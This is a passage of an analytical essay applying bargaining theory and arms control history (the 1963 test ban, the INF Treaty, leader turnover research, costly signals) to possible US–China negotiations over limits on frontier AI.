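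Private information about resolve fits this stage better than any other. The Americans improved their offer, and their negotiator sounded out the Soviets informally. If Kuznetsov did hear the number six, Moscow had good reason to treat seven as an opening position and wait. The Americans could not tell whether three was the Soviet limit.

But the Soviet position then hardened. In July the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to accept on-site inspection, according to Real Time 1960s' *Agreement Reached on Nuclear Test Ban*. If ignorance of each other's limits had been the only obstacle, a few more offers should soon have removed it. A government might withdraw an offer as a tactic, but screening would not lead one to expect that.

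The sides were also further apart than they looked from the two numbers alone. Fearon lists both the number of inspections and how they would be conducted as the main sticking points. Seven inspections under tight Soviet restrictions might have been worth less to Washington than three under loose ones, so a compromise on five would have left much of the dispute unsettled.

Domestic opposition and fear of spying were probably more important than private information. The Office of the Historian's *February 1963* list of documents shows that John McCone, the director of central intelligence, drafted a rebuttal of the arms control agency's paper on the treaty that month. American senators insisted on inspections for any complete ban. Khrushchev did not believe that the inspectors would refrain from spying, and told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that a mouse in a room with cheese will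 always go for the cheese. Fearon classes this as a commitment problem, because the United States could not bind itself not to spy. If the Senate required more inspection than Khrushchev would risk, there was no bargaining range for a complete ban, but the documents do not show whether that was so. Private information may have delayed the negotiators by some months in early 1963, but it does not account for their failure to ban underground tests.

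The last stage took only ten days. The three governments met in Moscow and, on 25 July 1963, initialled a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fearon attributes the treaty's success to the absence of inspections. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance and could respond by resuming its own. The governments dropped the part of the ban they could not check and signed the rest, as we would expect if fear of cheating had caused the delay.

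However, fear of cheating does not explain the timing of the limited test ban, because a treaty that needed no inspectors in 1963 would probably have needed none a few years earlier. Fearon writes that Kennedy, and probably Khrushchev, saw the limited ban as only part of what they wanted, so both may have passed it over while they hoped for more. Harriman, who negotiated the treaty, thought that Khrushchev wanted it in July because of his quarrel with China. The Chinese would not join a ban, so a treaty with many signatories would isolate them. If Harriman was right, the agreement had become more valuable to Moscow, and neither side needed to learn anything new about the other's resolve. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* shows him still "beginning to piece together" this theory on 18 July, a week before he initialled the treaty, so the Americans could settle without being sure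 why the Soviet Union wanted to.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and in that time the governments failed to agree on inspections. The crisis could fit the explanation that private information about resolve had delayed a deal, since it showed each leader how much danger the other would accept. But it may have mattered more by making both leaders more afraid of an unrestrained contest.

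### Holding out in the early Cold War

The test ban was one part of a larger arms race, which Fearon explains mainly by hard bargaining. He was responding to the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unlimited race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with the Soviet Union, so there was no bargaining range. Fearon agrees that the talks of that decade were not serious. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, used them mainly to compete for public opinion. Dulles supported the 1955 Open Skies plan, which would have let each country photograph the other from the air, to divert pressure for arms control while the United States was doing well in the race.

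Yet Dulles and Eisenhower also thought the race was costly. In a June 1955 memo, Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. Fearon reads the memo as war-of-attrition reasoning, since Dulles expected the Soviet Union to back down first and thought the eventual terms would be worth the wait.

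The memo is good evidence of what Dulles believed, but it is hard to use against Evangelista's account. If Dulles expected the Soviet Union to give way soon, he would have refused any agreement available in 1955, as Evangelista says he would. Fearon and Evangelista disagree about whether some agreement would have left both countries better off than racing indefinitely. Fearon infers that one existed because both sides found the race expensive. That expense makes such an agreement likely, but it doesn't show what the terms would have been.

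Dulles also had to guess how long Soviet leaders would bear the cost. They bore it for more than three decades, and he might have valued an early agreement more highly if he had known they would. Fearon's main example of holding out may therefore also be a case of private information about resolve, unless Soviet leaders were equally unsure how long they could last.

Domestic opposition could have produced the same policy. Evangelista argues that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who did not regard the race as costly, could block concessions. Fearon answers that they had no formal veto, though their testimony to Congress could sometimes serve as one. He concedes that if Eisenhower could not have overruled them, Dulles's reasoning was enough to explain the policy but not necessary for it.

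Fearon has stronger evidence on monitoring. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations both said that they could not enforce an agreement without the inspections that Moscow refused. The two governments could not have bargained seriously over missiles until the early 1960s, when reconnaissance satellites made it possible to count them from space, so poor monitoring probably delayed the start of the talks. But they did not conclude SALT I until 1972, which suggests that monitoring was not the only obstacle. Disagreement over terms also delayed the agreement, mainly over the number and placement of anti-missile systems, which other missiles to count, and how many each side could keep.

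Fearon's more distinctive claim, that states hold out longer when they expect an agreement to last, has less support. He points out that territorial disputes, such as Russia and Japan's over the Kuril Islands, can go on for decades, while governments often settle short-term matters such as joint intervention in currency markets. But borders differ from exchange rates in many other ways, and Fearon doubts that the effect would show up in a small number of cases.

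### Uncertainty without probabilities

Dulles did not put a figure on the chance that the Soviet Union would tire first. Bargaining models require such a figure. In the screening example, it is *q*, the chance that the receiver is unresolved. Nelson (2018), in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management*, argues that arms control negotiators rarely have probabilities they can trust. She uses "risk" for choices with known odds and "uncertainty" for the rest. Intelligence agencies estimate what a rival has and intends, but they lack too much information for anyone to be very confident in the estimates. Even weapons that both sides know about can be hard to compare. Talks once stalled because negotiators could not decide how many Soviet SS-20 missiles equaled one American Pershing.

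Nelson draws on research into how individuals make decisions. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People avoid betting on it and prefer a gamble with stated odds, even if those odds are no better. When the odds of every option are unknown, people tend to put off the decision, or to use rules of thumb if they cannot delay. Nelson finds that arms control negotiators tend to plan for the worst case, to consider one type of weapon in isolation, and to count weapons because it is too difficult to estimate what would happen in a war.

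Whether this lengthens talks depends on what a government is unsure about. In the earlier example with a single offer, the low offer was worth 0.45 + 0.30*q* to the proposer and the safe one 0.60. Suppose the proposer knows only that *q* lies between 0.3 and 0.8. The low offer is then worth between 0.54 and 0.69. A proposer that judges each option by its worst case will make the safe offer, and the receiver will accept it at once. When the uncertainty is about a rival's resolve, judging offers this way therefore avoids the delay that screening would cause.

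Worst-case thinking about cheating has the opposite effect. Suppose the proposer knows the receiver's limit, but the agreement could be worth anything from 0.35 to 0.60 to the proposer, depending on whether the receiver cheats. If the proposer is sure of getting 0.45 without an agreement, it will refuse to sign because it might get only 0.35, and more evidence about the receiver's resolve won't change its mind. If it fears that it could get as little as 0.20 without an agreement, it will sign. Governments that think this way about AI could either rush into an agreement or avoid one, depending on whether they fear a rival's cheating or an unrestricted race more.

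A defender of the models could reply that a government choosing between two offers acts as if it had a probability in mind, even if it never states one. Nelson objects to this argument, saying that treating invented probabilities as real leads negotiators to set poor goals. The argument also supports only part of the screening model, because the receiver must predict the next offers, which requires knowing what the proposer believes about it. Two governments with no common basis for estimating *q* may each expect the other to give way, and the rapid series of improving offers may never begin.

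Following the negotiation scholar Gilbert Winham, Nelson also argues that one should not expect compromise and convergence when talks succeed as a search for information. In 1974, for example, the American side went into a summit in Vladivostok wanting to learn what the Soviet arsenal contained. Two governments may be learning a great deal about each other while their formal positions stay the same. Her evidence for her overall account consists of historical illustrations, however, and she does not show that talks with more uncertainty last longer.

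### How long negotiations last

Nelson's dissertation, *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control* (Nelson 2013), contains the most relevant data on how long negotiations last. It covers 43 arms control negotiations between 1945 and 2010, 21 of them bilateral. Students researched each one and recorded its length, aims and result, but no second coder checked their work. Thirty-five of the 43 (81 percent) produced an agreement. All five negotiations on the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, as did eight of eleven on limiting the weapons themselves, but only four of seven on restricting tests. There were so few cases that one more success would have raised the rate for tests from 57 to 71 percent.

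About three quarters of the negotiations ended within four years, whether they succeeded or failed, and the longest lasted 17. Nelson suggests that officials scale back their efforts after four years, because only about half of the remaining talks succeeded over the next six. But that group included only about eleven talks, which may have lasted longer because their subjects were difficult. About 14 percent of the successful negotiations were still going after ten years, and officials who followed her advice might have abandoned them.

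These figures allow a rough check of Fearon's attrition model. If each side knows what the agreements are worth to the other, talks in the model end at a constant rate. A rate that leaves a quarter of them unfinished after four years would leave about 3 percent after ten, far fewer than Nelson found. Talks therefore became less likely to end the longer they went on. Private information could cause this, because the least resolved governments concede early and leave the most resolved ones facing each other. But in Fearon's example with private costs, the rate falls by no more than half, while in Nelson's data it falls from about 35 percent a year to about 10 percent. Some subjects are also harder to settle than others, and that alone could explain the whole pattern.

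The Mutual and Balanced Force Reduction talks on conventional forces in Europe, one of the longest negotiations in the data, ended in 1989 without an agreement. Nelson blames a lack of interest among senior leaders, who saw little threat, and proposals that would have done little to reduce whatever threat existed. Governments that lose little by waiting have little reason to hurry, even if they understand each other perfectly.

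Nelson also summarises a study by Simonelli (2011) of 168 multilateral agreements, in which outside facilitators tended to lengthen security negotiations and shorten others. This seems to contradict Leventoğlu and Tarar's suggestion that mediators could speed up bargaining, but governments may call in a facilitator because talks have already stalled. She describes another study, in which Druckman (2001) examined 34 international negotiations and found that outside events often caused abrupt changes in security talks and helped the parties agree. The test ban of July 1963 fits that pattern if Harriman was right about China. But an outside event can reveal a government's resolve or change what it wants, so the pattern supports more than one explanation.

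None of these studies measures the time before talks begin, so the typical length of four years doesn't include it. Nelson included only negotiations that took place, involved the United States and left enough documents in English. Simonelli's sample consists of agreements, so it also leaves out talks that failed. Fearon expects governments not to bargain seriously until they think they could enforce a deal. For a new technology such as AI, that wait could be longer than the negotiation itself.

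Trade talks show the effect of deadlines more clearly than arms control talks do. In the Kennedy Round of tariff negotiations, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's negotiating authority expired. In the later Uruguay Round, they let similar deadlines pass three times. Fearon takes both as cases of states waiting for each other to give way. A deadline helps only if the parties believe that nobody will extend it, and two governments negotiating over AI have no legislature above them to impose such a deadline.

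There have been far more labour disputes than arms control talks, so researchers can test bargaining models on them statistically. Fearon cites a review by the economists John Kennan and Robert Wilson, in which war-of-attrition models tended to fit strike data better than models with continuous offers. Firms and unions can propose a compromise at any point in a strike, yet they often behave as if each were waiting for the other to quit. This counts against the Coase conjecture, which predicts quick settlements. But a strike costs both sides money from the first day, whereas two countries racing to develop AI may benefit from delay, so the length of strikes is not a reliable basis for predicting how long such governments would hold out.

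## How a change of leader alters the other side's uncertainty

The test ban talks began under Eisenhower and ended under Kennedy, so Khrushchev, after years of judging how much one American president would tolerate, had to start again with another. Political scientists disagree about how such a change affects the chance of agreement. Several have found that disputes involving new leaders are more dangerous or last longer, and suggest the reason is that rivals do not yet know how resolved the newcomer is. Jane Vaynman, by contrast, argues that political upheaval in a rival country makes arms control agreements more likely.

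### Why rivals test new leaders

In *The Turnover Trap*, Wolford (2007) modelled crisis bargaining between states whose leaders can change. He assumed that successive leaders of a state may differ in resolve, that each leader's resolve is private information, and that a leader's chance of losing office depends on how the leader bargains and how conflicts turn out. New leaders have reason to act tough early because a reputation for resolve should bring better offers later. Rivals know this, so they discount the tough talk and push harder to find out how resolved the new leader is. Amanda Licht, who later tested the idea with Wolford, explains in Binghamton University's *Turnover test* that neither leader wants a conflict, yet both act in ways that risk one.

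In the screening example, an unresolved government would settle for 0.25 a year and a resolved one for 0.40. Suppose an unresolved new leader can pass for a resolved one by standing firm through a crisis, at a loss of 0.30. The reputation then brings an extra 0.15 a year, so, ignoring discounting, the bluff is worthwhile only if the leader expects more than two further years in office. The leader gains nothing from bluffing if the rival already knows how resolved the leader is.

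The trap therefore arises only when the rival is unsure about the leader and the leader expects to stay in office. In *Same as the Old Boss?* (2021), Wu, Licht and Wolford expected both conditions to hold for new democratic leaders from outside the predecessor's coalition and for new autocrats who inherit that coalition. Rivals do not know the democratic outsider well, and such a leader can usually count on a full term. The autocrat who inherits a coalition is also fairly secure, and rivals are unsure what to expect because this leader is freer to change policy than a democrat who inherits a party and its voters. An autocrat who seizes power from outside the coalition may be too busy with enemies at home, or may fall too soon, for a foreign test to be worthwhile.

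Their evidence comes from strategic rivals between 1918 and 2007. Disputes became less likely to escalate the longer a leader had been in office, but only for the two kinds of leader they had picked out. Inexperience alone would be a poor explanation, because it should affect all new leaders alike. However, the finding concerns military disputes, and Ratner points out in *The Leftovers* that wars remain rare even when new leaders or their rivals threaten force.

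Smith and Spaniel (2019), in *Militarized Disputes, Uncertainty, and Leader Tenure*, studied how long disputes last. In their model, a war's length and intensity approach zero as the side making offers becomes nearly certain of its opponent's type. They could not observe that certainty directly, so they used the leader's time in office as a proxy, because rivals have had less time to gather intelligence on a newer leader (Game Theory 101, *Leaders, Uncertainty, and Tenure*).

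One estimate is that a crisis is 25.3 percent more likely to last one month under a new leader than under one who has been in office for four years. If 40 of every 100 crises under the experienced leaders lasted a month, about 50 of every 100 under new leaders would. This does not mean that the crises were 25 percent longer, and it is weak evidence about negotiations that take years.

A leader's behaviour could also change with time in office even if rivals learned nothing. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, argue that a leader's supporters become more loyal over time because they expect more rewards, and that this affects whether leaders start disputes and how hard they pursue them. For civil wars, *Domestic institutions, leader tenure and the duration of civil war* predicts instead that longer-tenured leaders tend to fight longer wars, because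 their policies are predictable and their opponents have chosen to fight anyway. When both sides know each other well and still fight, the cause is less likely to be hidden resolve.

More doubt about resolve can lengthen or shorten delay. In the screening example with yearly offers, suppose a new leader takes over the receiving government, and the proposer now sees a 60 percent chance that the receiver is unresolved. If the earlier estimate was 20 percent, a resolved receiver now waits a year for terms it would have got at once. If the earlier estimate was 99 percent, the wait could fall from five years to one.

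### Why doubt about a rival can open a deal

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that political volatility makes governments less sure about a different unknown, whether a rival would break an agreement. By volatility she means significant political changes that raise the possibility of a new foreign policy, such as a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest. The change only has to make foreign governments less confident in what they believed before, even if they don't think it is for the better.

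She treats a government as confident when it sees either a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance that its rival has strong incentives to cheat, and as most uncertain at 50 percent. Volatility moves its belief from either extreme toward 50 percent, which can lead to an agreement in two ways. Governments that had trusted each other and relied on informal restraint may hedge by signing a formal agreement with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports. Governments that had expected cheating, and so had no agreement, may risk one if it comes with intensive monitoring.

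In the earlier breakout example, a faithfully kept even split was worth 50 points to each government, and racing was worth 30. If the rival cheats undetected, the victim's chance of winning falls to 25 percent, which leaves it with 25 − 20 = 5 points. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that a government loses 2 points in exposed secrets under light monitoring, which reveals cheating in time in 60 percent of cases. It loses 5 points under intensive monitoring, which always reveals cheating in time. A government that catches its rival goes back to racing but does not recover the points it lost to monitoring. If *p* is the chance that the rival would cheat, an agreement is worth 50 − 45*p* without monitoring, 48 − 30*p* with light monitoring and 45 − 20*p* with intensive monitoring.

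| Chance that the rival would cheat | No monitoring | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Racing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.5 | 45 | 43 | 30 | Informal restraint |
| 20% | 41 | 42 | 41 | 30 | Light monitoring |
| 50% | 27.5 | 33 | 35 | 30 | Intensive monitoring |
| 70% | 18.5 | 27 | 31 | 30 | Intensive monitoring |
| 90% | 9.5 | 21 | 27 | 30 | Racing |

If the government believes there is a 90 percent chance that its rival will cheat, even the best agreement is worth only 27, so the government races. At 50 percent, an agreement with intensive monitoring is worth 35 and the government will sign. It will also sign at 70 percent, although it still thinks its rival will probably cheat, because the monitoring limits its loss if that happens. In Vaynman's argument, therefore, a government can sign without trusting its rival or knowing that the new leader is a reformer.

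The argument depends on effective monitoring. If the best inspections used up 5 points but caught only 60 percent of cheating in time, an agreement at 50 percent would be worth 30, the same as racing. Volatility also adds little when a government is already unsure of its rival. The calculation covers only one government's decision, but both governments must accept an agreement.

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, the date of the first she could identify. This broad category includes demilitarised zones and limits that winners impose on losers. Her dissertation, *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2014), which has the same title as the book, tested the theory on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. According to its list of contents, she measured volatility by changes of cabinet or chief executive and by demonstrations, riots or strikes. Both measures were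 associated with a higher likelihood of agreement after she controlled for other influences. As she expected, the effect on monitoring depended on how the two states had got along before.

A higher likelihood of agreement alone would not show that uncertainty was the cause, because a new leader may simply want a deal more than the old one did. The monitoring results are better evidence, because former enemies who signed because they now trusted each other would have little reason to agree to intrusive inspections. But states made only 225 agreements in three centuries, fewer than one a year worldwide. Most political upheavals have therefore not led to arms control, and even a large proportional increase in the likelihood of agreement may leave it low.

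### The 1987 missile treaty

Vaynman's main case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a class of land-based missiles and allow inspections to verify this. Talks in the early 1980s had failed. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and American officials were unsure what to make of him. On 10 September 1987, with negotiations stalled, President Reagan met his advisers to settle the remaining issues, starting with how much verification to require. Vaynman reports that they argued over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate.

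In December 1986, Gorbachev's advisers wrote memos about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and Republican losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman infers that Soviet leaders must have wondered whether these pressures had made the US government serious about restraint, though she acknowledges that precise accounts are scarce. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987.

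Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, put more weight on a change in what Moscow wanted. They describe the INF treaty as hugely unequal and as a logical result of the "new thinking" in Soviet foreign policy, which had begun before Gorbachev announced it. The treaty was all Moscow could salvage from a much larger proposal to abolish nuclear weapons. On this account, Moscow would have made large concessions however uncertain the Americans were.

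The two explanations can both be right because they concern different governments. New thinking explains why Moscow offered so much, and American doubt explains why Washington tested the offer with inspections instead of dismissing it or trusting it. The Miami argument fits Vaynman's account of the American side well. Her account of the Soviet side is weaker, because the memos show that officials noticed Reagan's troubles but don't show that this changed their willingness to sign.

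### Whether the two arguments conflict

Wolford's argument and Vaynman's can both hold for the same new leader, because a new leader can create uncertainty about both resolve and compliance. Wolford and those who followed him study how uncertainty about resolve affects whether a dispute will escalate or drag on, while Vaynman studies how uncertainty about compliance affects whether two governments will sign an agreement they would otherwise have refused.

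They may also matter at different times. Kennedy, a Democrat who succeeded a Republican, faced the Cuban missile crisis in his second year, and his envoy Harriman initialled the test ban the year after. Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty after two years and nine months in office. In both cases the other side had had time to learn how the new leader behaved, though perhaps not enough to remove all doubt. Two cases that ended in treaties cannot establish a rule, and many leaders have reached their third year without signing one.

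The arguments differ on what a government should do when its rival has just changed leader. The government can press the new leader to learn how resolved he is, or propose a closely monitored agreement while its old beliefs about the rival are in doubt. Pressing may eliminate the opportunity that Vaynman describes, since a new leader who wants to look tough will not want to accept intrusive inspections under pressure.

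Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, found that changes of leader had no consistent effect on countries' orders of weapons from their existing suppliers between 1950 and 2022. He had expected orders to fall because suppliers would be less sure of a new leader's intentions. A change of leader had no statistically significant effect in any of his four main models. A change in the ruling coalition had a significant effect in only one, where it reduced the probability of an order by 1.5 percent. The effect was no clearer in autocracies. Suppliers and their customers usually have interests in common, so this null result does not refute studies of rivals, but it suggests that doubt about a new leader does not necessarily change what governments do.

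### Waiting for a rival's successor

A future leader can affect talks before taking office, because the other side may prefer to wait for the change. *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace* (Schub, 2020) considers states that spend heavily to deter a rival. Such a state may prefer war if the spending looks permanent. If the rival may soon have a new leader, the state has reason to wait, since deterring the new leader may cost less and, if not, war is still possible later. According to The World's *The leftovers* (2021), Schub found that when a rival spent heavily on its military, two changes of its leader in the past ten years lowered the yearly chance of going to war with it by about 2 percentage points, compared with no changes. When the rival spent little, turnover had no measurable effect.

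Waiting for a new leader preserves peace in Schub's case, but it prolongs the race in talks on limiting AI. Suppose racing is worth 0.30 a year to a government, and its rival's present leader offers an agreement worth 0.40 a year. The next leader is equally likely to offer 0.55 or 0.25, so the average offer is still 0.40. But the government can refuse 0.25 and keep racing, so it expects (0.55 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.425 a year after the change. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.4125 if the change is one year away, 0.401 if it is two years away and 0.382 if it is four. The government will therefore turn down the 0.40 if it expects a successor within about two years, and accept it if the wait is much longer.

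This assumes that signing today would rule out a better offer tomorrow. If the agreement expired when the present leader left office, the government would get 0.40 in the meantime and still have its chance at 0.55. It would always do better to sign, as long as it gave up nothing irreversible. A short agreement therefore removes much of the reason to wait, but it may not do so if it opens data centres to foreign inspectors, because a government cannot recover leaked secrets.

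Governments can also expect too much of a successor. *A certain gamble* (2023) argues that a new leader may bring more conciliatory policies, but that a rivalry should end only when the country's governing institutions change.

### Whether a deal outlasts the leader who signed it

A successor may also drop an agreement that the predecessor signed. The research that Mehrl reviews links changes of leader to withdrawals from alliances and other treaties, but also to the end of ongoing wars and trade disputes, so a new leader can break a deadlock too. Both effects tend to be stronger when the new leader has different supporters from the predecessor and when the country is not a democracy.

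The legal form of an agreement matters too. Ratner notes that treaties have the force of law in the United States and in theory bind every president, while the standing of less formal agreements is increasingly unclear. His example is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the Obama administration negotiated and the first Trump administration left.

Turnover can sometimes help enforce an agreement. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models states that refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated for as long as that leader stays in office. Citizens then have reason to remove the cheater, if they can do so easily enough, and cooperation can resume under someone else. The threat would probably be weaker against an autocrat, whom citizens cannot easily remove.

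In the United States, a treaty also needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, used a formal model and paired comparisons of major treaties to examine whether hawkish presidents win these votes more easily. Doves have a credibility problem when they recommend arms reductions. They can overcome it by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators, but this requires concessions, usually more defence effort in areas that the treaty does not cover. The paper concludes that doves do not necessarily fail more often, but that they have to make larger concessions than hawks for the same support.

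The premium can make a president harder for a rival to judge. If a dovish president won senators over to an AI limit by promising more money for military AI outside the agreement, Beijing would see both restraint and a build-up. It could not easily tell whether the spending was meant to win ratification or to prepare for a breakout. A hawk could get the same treaty ratified with less spending, which would send a clearer signal.

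### The political calendar in Washington and Beijing

None of these studies covers AI talks, so applying them to the United States and China requires inference. Each country has had years to observe the other's current leader. Xi Jinping took power in 2012, and Donald Trump is in the sixth year of his two terms. If time in office reduces uncertainty about resolve, the leaders' inexperience is a poor explanation for the lack of an AI limit in 2026. However, the studies measure experience in general, and China may learn little from Trump's record on tariffs about how much danger from AI he would accept.

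The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 changed what Trump can deliver more than what others know about his resolve. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 in the House. From January 2027 they will be able to block parts of his legislation, investigate his administration and hold up appointments, according to *US Midterms 2026* (Financial Express, 2026). If every senator voted and all 54 Democrats supported an AI treaty, Trump would still need 13 Republicans to reach the 67 votes needed for Senate approval, so Beijing now has to estimate what both parties would accept.

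In 1986, too, a Republican president lost ground in a midterm election, and Reagan signed the INF Treaty with the Soviet Union 13 months later, in December 1987. Vaynman's statistical results do not directly cover a midterm defeat, because it is not a change of executive, a riot or a strike. The parallel with 1986 is more useful as a guide to timing. After Reagan signed the treaty, the Senate demanded the entire negotiating record. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes growing fears that election politics would delay a decision until 1989, before an approaching summit in Moscow pushed the Senate to approve the treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988. A Trump administration on the same schedule would have to sign an AI treaty by the end of 2027.

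The Chinese Communist Party is due to hold its next five-yearly congress in 2027. If Xi keeps his posts, there will be no new leader to test, though foreign governments will look for hints about the succession. According to Old Dominion University, where Wu works, foreign governments adjust their policies when an election or party congress approaches, before they know who will take over. A successor chosen from within the party's leadership would be an autocrat inheriting a coalition. Wu, Licht and Wolford found that disputes were most likely to escalate under this kind of leader and one other, early in their tenure.

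Trump cannot be elected again, so a new American president will take office on 20 January 2029. In the terms of the turnover studies, a Republican would be an heir and a Democrat would be a non-heir, the kind of leader rivals are most likely to test. The presidency has changed hands three times in the past ten years, while China has had no change of leader. Beijing therefore has more reason than Washington to wait for a successor, and that reason will grow as 2029 approaches. In the example above, a government was close to indifferent about waiting when the change was two years away, but clearly preferred to wait when it was one year away.

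When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he told him that their countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He could have said this whatever he intended, so it is weak evidence of what he would do. Still, if Chinese officials took it at face value, it would suggest that American goodwill might not last beyond the end of his term in January 2029. They would then have reason to accept terms that benefit China before that date, and to avoid permanent concessions in return for promises that only Trump means to keep.

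Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, has the United States and China striking their deal in 2029. Beijing would know least about the American president's resolve then, because it would be the first year of a new presidency. If Vaynman is right, a closely monitored agreement that either government would previously have refused might also become worth the risk that year.

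## What can be learned from promises that cannot be checked

Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen was cheap talk, a statement the speaker loses nothing by making. The two governments have also made more specific promises about AI, again without any procedure for checking them. Another government can learn something from such a promise only if some governments would have been unwilling to make it.

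### When a promise is evidence

Suppose Beijing sees a 40 percent chance that the American government is honest, meaning that it would keep a promise not to train AI systems above a certain size. Washington then makes the promise. If an honest government would be sure to make it, and a dishonest one would make it with probability *s*, Bayes' rule puts the chance that Washington is honest at

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*s*).

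The value of *s* depends on what a dishonest government gains and risks by promising. Say the promise gets it better terms worth 5 points. Even without inspectors, a leak might expose the cheating, and the government puts that chance at one in four. If it would lose 8 points' worth of support at home when exposed, its expected loss is 2 points, which is less than the 5 it gains, so every dishonest government makes the promise. Then *s* is 1, and Beijing's estimate stays at 40 percent.

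Suppose the penalty for exposure is 24 points instead, perhaps because the president's own voters want the limit. The expected penalty is then 6 points, more than the promise is worth, so most dishonest governments don't make it. If one in three of them is confident enough of its secrecy to promise anyway, *s* is one third and Beijing's estimate rises to 67 percent, although Washington has used exactly the same words.

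Resolve is separate from the intention to comply, so a promise can be good evidence of Washington's honesty even if Beijing learns nothing from it about how hard Washington will bargain.

### Four kinds of costly signal

The usual list of costly signals for AI comes from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The brief sorts the signals by when the government incurs their cost.

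| Kind of cost | When the government pays | CSET's example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Facilities for testing AI systems |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Accounting for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost through its later conduct | Investment in AI models that people can interpret |

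CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender would lose something by backing down. That definition covers tying hands but not sunk costs. Some of CSET's examples may also be weak signals. Even a government that intends to race at full speed has reasons to want testing facilities and models it can interpret, so a rival cannot infer much from seeing it pay for them.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the same four kinds of cost to the harder problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Sunk costs can show resolve, but they work badly here. Suppose a frightened rival will attack unless the United States reassures it, and the attack would leave any American government 20 points worse off. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 points to prevent the attack. An aggressive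 government would give up even more, because preventing the attack also preserves its chance to dominate the rival later, so it can match any sacrifice a restrained government would make. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

Tying hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as an aggressive government's gain from exploiting its lead. In Patell and Guest's model, both kinds of government then make the promise and keep it. The rival can therefore rely on the promise, even though it learns nothing from it about which kind of government it faces.

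Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties are large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and a state that had pulled far ahead would have little to fear from foreign disapproval. A successor can also repudiate the promise, or the same leaders can become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. A reducible cost, such as assets that a third party holds and returns only if the government keeps its promise, doesn't depend on voters or foreign opinion. But if AI made the economy grow very fast, a deposit that looks enormous today could become trivial.

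These objections are strongest when rivals are sure that a decisive lead is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would abuse it. Patell and Guest think real governments doubt all three, so a weaker signal might be enough to stop them from attacking. A promise has to be more credible to win agreement to a limit on frontier AI, because a government that signs gives up its own freedom to race.

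### Two pledges on human control

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the point.

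Both governments probably gave up very little by making the pledge. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the nuclear powers already agree that the danger of an accidental nuclear exchange outweighs any benefit of automating a retaliatory launch. Suppose each government was already 95 percent sure that the other would keep humans in control. Even if a government with other plans would have made the pledge only one time in three, hearing it would raise that confidence only to 98 percent. In the earlier example, an equally informative promise raised Beijing's estimate from 40 to 67 percent because Beijing was much less certain beforehand.

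The pledge also reveals little about resolve. A government could keep it while training AI systems as fast as possible, so it could make the pledge whether or not it feared the AI race. Biden also had little to lose by making it. As the German broadcaster DW noted, Trump was due to take office two months later, so Biden would not have been the president to break the pledge or face the consequences.

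The second pledge covers more military decisions, but its content is less certain. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the statement that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

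The Chinese account does not mention military decisions. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Beijing may regard Xi's general wording as covering military decisions, or it may have agreed to less than Bessent said. In 2024, by contrast, both governments' summaries included the nuclear point.

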